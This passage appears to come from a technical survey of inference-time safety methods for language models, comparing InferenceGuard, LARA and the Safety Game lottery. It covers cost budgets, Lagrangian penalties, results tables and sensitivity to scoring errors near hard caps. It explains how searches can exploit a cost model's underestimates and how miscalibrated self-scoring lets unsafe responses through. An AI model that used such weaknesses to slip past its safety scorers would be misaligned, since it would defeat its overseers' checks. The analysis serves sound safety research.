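The theorem covers an ideal version of the method, in which some policy has a finite average penalty and the program finds the best one. In practice, Ji and colleagues replace the infinite penalty with a large number n. Breaking the budget in one response out of n then adds only about 1 to the average penalty, so the limit becomes a soft penalty again. The theory also assumes that costs are never negative, but most of the average costs they report are below zero. Unless the software discards negative scores, a harmless passage could restore budget that a harmful one had used.

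The program searches for a good response in blocks of 32 tokens:

1. It generates 128 possible continuations.
2. It penalises those that have used up the budget. In one version, a critic (a network with 0.7 billion parameters) also predicts whether the budget will last to the end and how helpful the response will be.
3. If no continuation is acceptable, it tries once more and avoids the tokens it has already used at each position.
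4. It keeps the best quarter and continues from there.

If the second attempt also fails, the program continues with what it has. Working in blocks helps because a method that commits to one token at a time cannot recover once the budget is used up.

Ji and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B and on Beaver-7B-v3, which had already undergone safety training. For comparison, they adapted other search methods to subtract a penalty of λ times the cost from the reward. They describe this as a Lagrangian approach, but they fixed λ, usually at 5, rather than adjusting it to meet a limit.

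| Model and method | Average reward | Average cost | Within budget (%) | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, no search | 6.15 | 1.33 | 29.5 | 1.1 |
| Alpaca, beam search with fixed penalty | 6.69 | −1.28 | 52.4 | 60 |
| Alpaca, InferenceGuard with critic | 6.81 | −1.01 | 91.0 | 71 |
| Beaver, no search | 5.83 | −2.89 | 75.9 | 1.2 |
| Beaver, beam search with fixed penalty | 8.63 | −4.21 | 87.4 | 64 |
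| Beaver, InferenceGuard with critic | 10.27 | −2.94 | 100 | 39 |

For both models, beam search with a fixed penalty had a lower average cost than InferenceGuard but exceeded the budget more often. Training and decoding worked together in the Beaver result, much as they did in OpenAI's JSON test.

For Alpaca, 9% of responses still exceeded the budget, so the working method is not almost surely safe even by its own measure. That measure is the same cost model that guided the search, so a score of 100% means only that, for every prompt, the search found a response that the cost model rated within budget. With 128 candidates per block, the search has many chances to find text whose cost the model underestimates, as in the overoptimisation experiments.

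A response can have a low cost and still be poor, as the results for ARGS, one of the rival methods, show. ARGS chooses each token by adding a score to the model's probability for that token. When the cost model supplied that score, 98.4% of Beaver's responses stayed within budget, but their average reward was only 0.01 and the published samples are barely readable.

InferenceGuard took 33 to 65 times as long per response as ordinary generation, while the value filter slowed generation only modestly at most settings. Ji and colleagues leave the study of deliberate attempts to defeat the safety measures to future work.

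### Soft decoding compared with fine-tuning

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, published in July 2026, tests whether steering a model's output during decoding works as well as fine-tuning the model. Its method, LARA, uses the same score as Safe RLHF, reward minus λ times cost, but leaves the model unchanged.

LARA chooses λ using a small set of prompts. It draws several responses to each, scores them for reward and cost, and calculates how the average cost would change if it reweighted the responses with different values of λ. The average cost falls steadily as λ rises, so a simple search finds the value that meets the limit. Any decoding method can then use the resulting score.

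This choice of λ is exact for an ideal reweighting of whole responses, which best-of-n sampling approximates. For methods that reweight tokens, the paper calls it a heuristic. The exact weight for a token would be the average of the exponentiated final score over every possible ending, which no program can compute for a real model. Token-level methods instead exponentiate a single score for the partial response, so the limit on average cost may not hold.

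The experiments used Llama and Qwen models with three billion parameters and 1,024 test prompts from BeaverTails. Safe RLHF, which changes the model's parameters, gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. Best-of-n sampling with LARA did best among the methods that leave the parameters unchanged. The reward and cost models used for evaluation scored its Llama responses as more helpful than those of SafeDPO, another fine-tuning method, and about as harmless. The token-level methods produced responses that were less harmful than the original model's, but also less helpful.

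A second evaluation, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, also ranked Safe RLHF first. But it rated best-of-n sampling almost the same with no safety penalty, with the λ that LARA chose, and with a much larger λ. The paper attributes this to GPT-4o mini's tendency to merge helpfulness and harmlessness into one impression of quality. Its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. That may be right, but one would also expect these results if the penalty mainly improved scores from similar cost models.

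Controlled decoding did best among the token-level methods, and the paper attributes this to the method's value estimate. ARGS instead scores incomplete responses with a reward model trained on complete ones. This suggests that the quality of the estimate for unfinished text matters a great deal, whichever rule uses it.

### Small errors near a hard cap

With a threshold, an error in a token's estimated value matters only if it puts the token on the wrong side, where it is wrongly allowed or blocked. In the three-token example with c = 0.5, an error of 0.2 in any value changes nothing, because every value is more than 0.2 from the threshold. With exponential reweighting, even a small error in one value changes the token probabilities. Einbinder and colleagues prove that if no value is off by more than η, the total variation distance between the intended and actual distributions is at most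 tanh(λη/2), which is about 0.20 for λ = 2 and η = 0.2.

The comparison reverses if a likely token lies near the threshold. With c = 0.75, an error of 0.1 can push token B from 0.8 to below the threshold. The filter then writes A every time instead of two-thirds of the time, which moves its distribution by 0.33. The same error moves the reweighted distribution by at most 0.10. In tests with random noise added to the value estimates, the filter still produced more harmless responses than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons, so large errors at the threshold may be uncommon. But those comparisons used the same uneven settings as before.

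Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Safety Game*, found the same weakness in a method that chooses between whole responses. Their program scores each candidate's helpfulness and risk relative to a refusal. It then chooses a lottery over the candidates that maximises average helpfulness while keeping average extra risk at or below a cap T. Because riskier answers are often more helpful, the best lottery usually lies at the cap, where a tiny change in a score can change the choice completely.

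For example, suppose the cap is 0.5 and the program has three options:

- Refusing has a helpfulness of 0 and a risk of 0.
- A cautious answer has a helpfulness of 1.1 and a risk of 0.54.
- A detailed answer has a helpfulness of 2 and a risk of 1.

The best lottery gives the cautious answer 93% of the time and refuses otherwise. If the cautious answer's risk score rises slightly, from 0.54 to 0.56, the best lottery instead gives the riskier, detailed answer half of the time and refuses the other half.

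This can happen because the cap limits the average risk over the lottery, so a refusal can offset a risky answer, just as harmless responses offset a harmful one in Safe RLHF. For repeatable results, Nguyen and Tran-Thanh also allow the program to take the most probable candidate instead of drawing at random. In the first lottery above, the program would then choose the cautious answer every time, even though its risk of 0.54 exceeds the cap.

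The paper offers two remedies for errors in the risk scores. One replaces the sharp cap with a smooth penalty, which the paper uses in the tests where a model scored its own answers and the scores were noisy. The other keeps the cap but lowers it by 2ε, where ε is the largest possible error in a risk score. The factor of two allows for an error in the candidate's score and another in the refusal's. If ε is 0.1, a cap of 0.5 becomes 0.3, which guarantees that the true average risk stays within 0.5. But ε is hard to know for prompts that nobody has tested.

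Limiting the average also has the advantage of letting the program use answers that a strict threshold would reject. On 440 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, with risk scores from a separate safety classifier, the lottery selected responses that people had labelled safe for 419, compared with 338 for the best fixed threshold. The threshold mostly missed answers that people considered safe but the classifier was unsure about.

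The result depends heavily on which model scores the candidates. When LLaMA-2-7B scored its own candidates, the method chose a response that fulfilled the unsafe request 5.1% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the best competing method. When the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B did the same, the method chose such a response 41.5% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the best competing method. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh attribute this to the small model's poorly calibrated scores, since the same selection rule did better with scores from the separate classifier.
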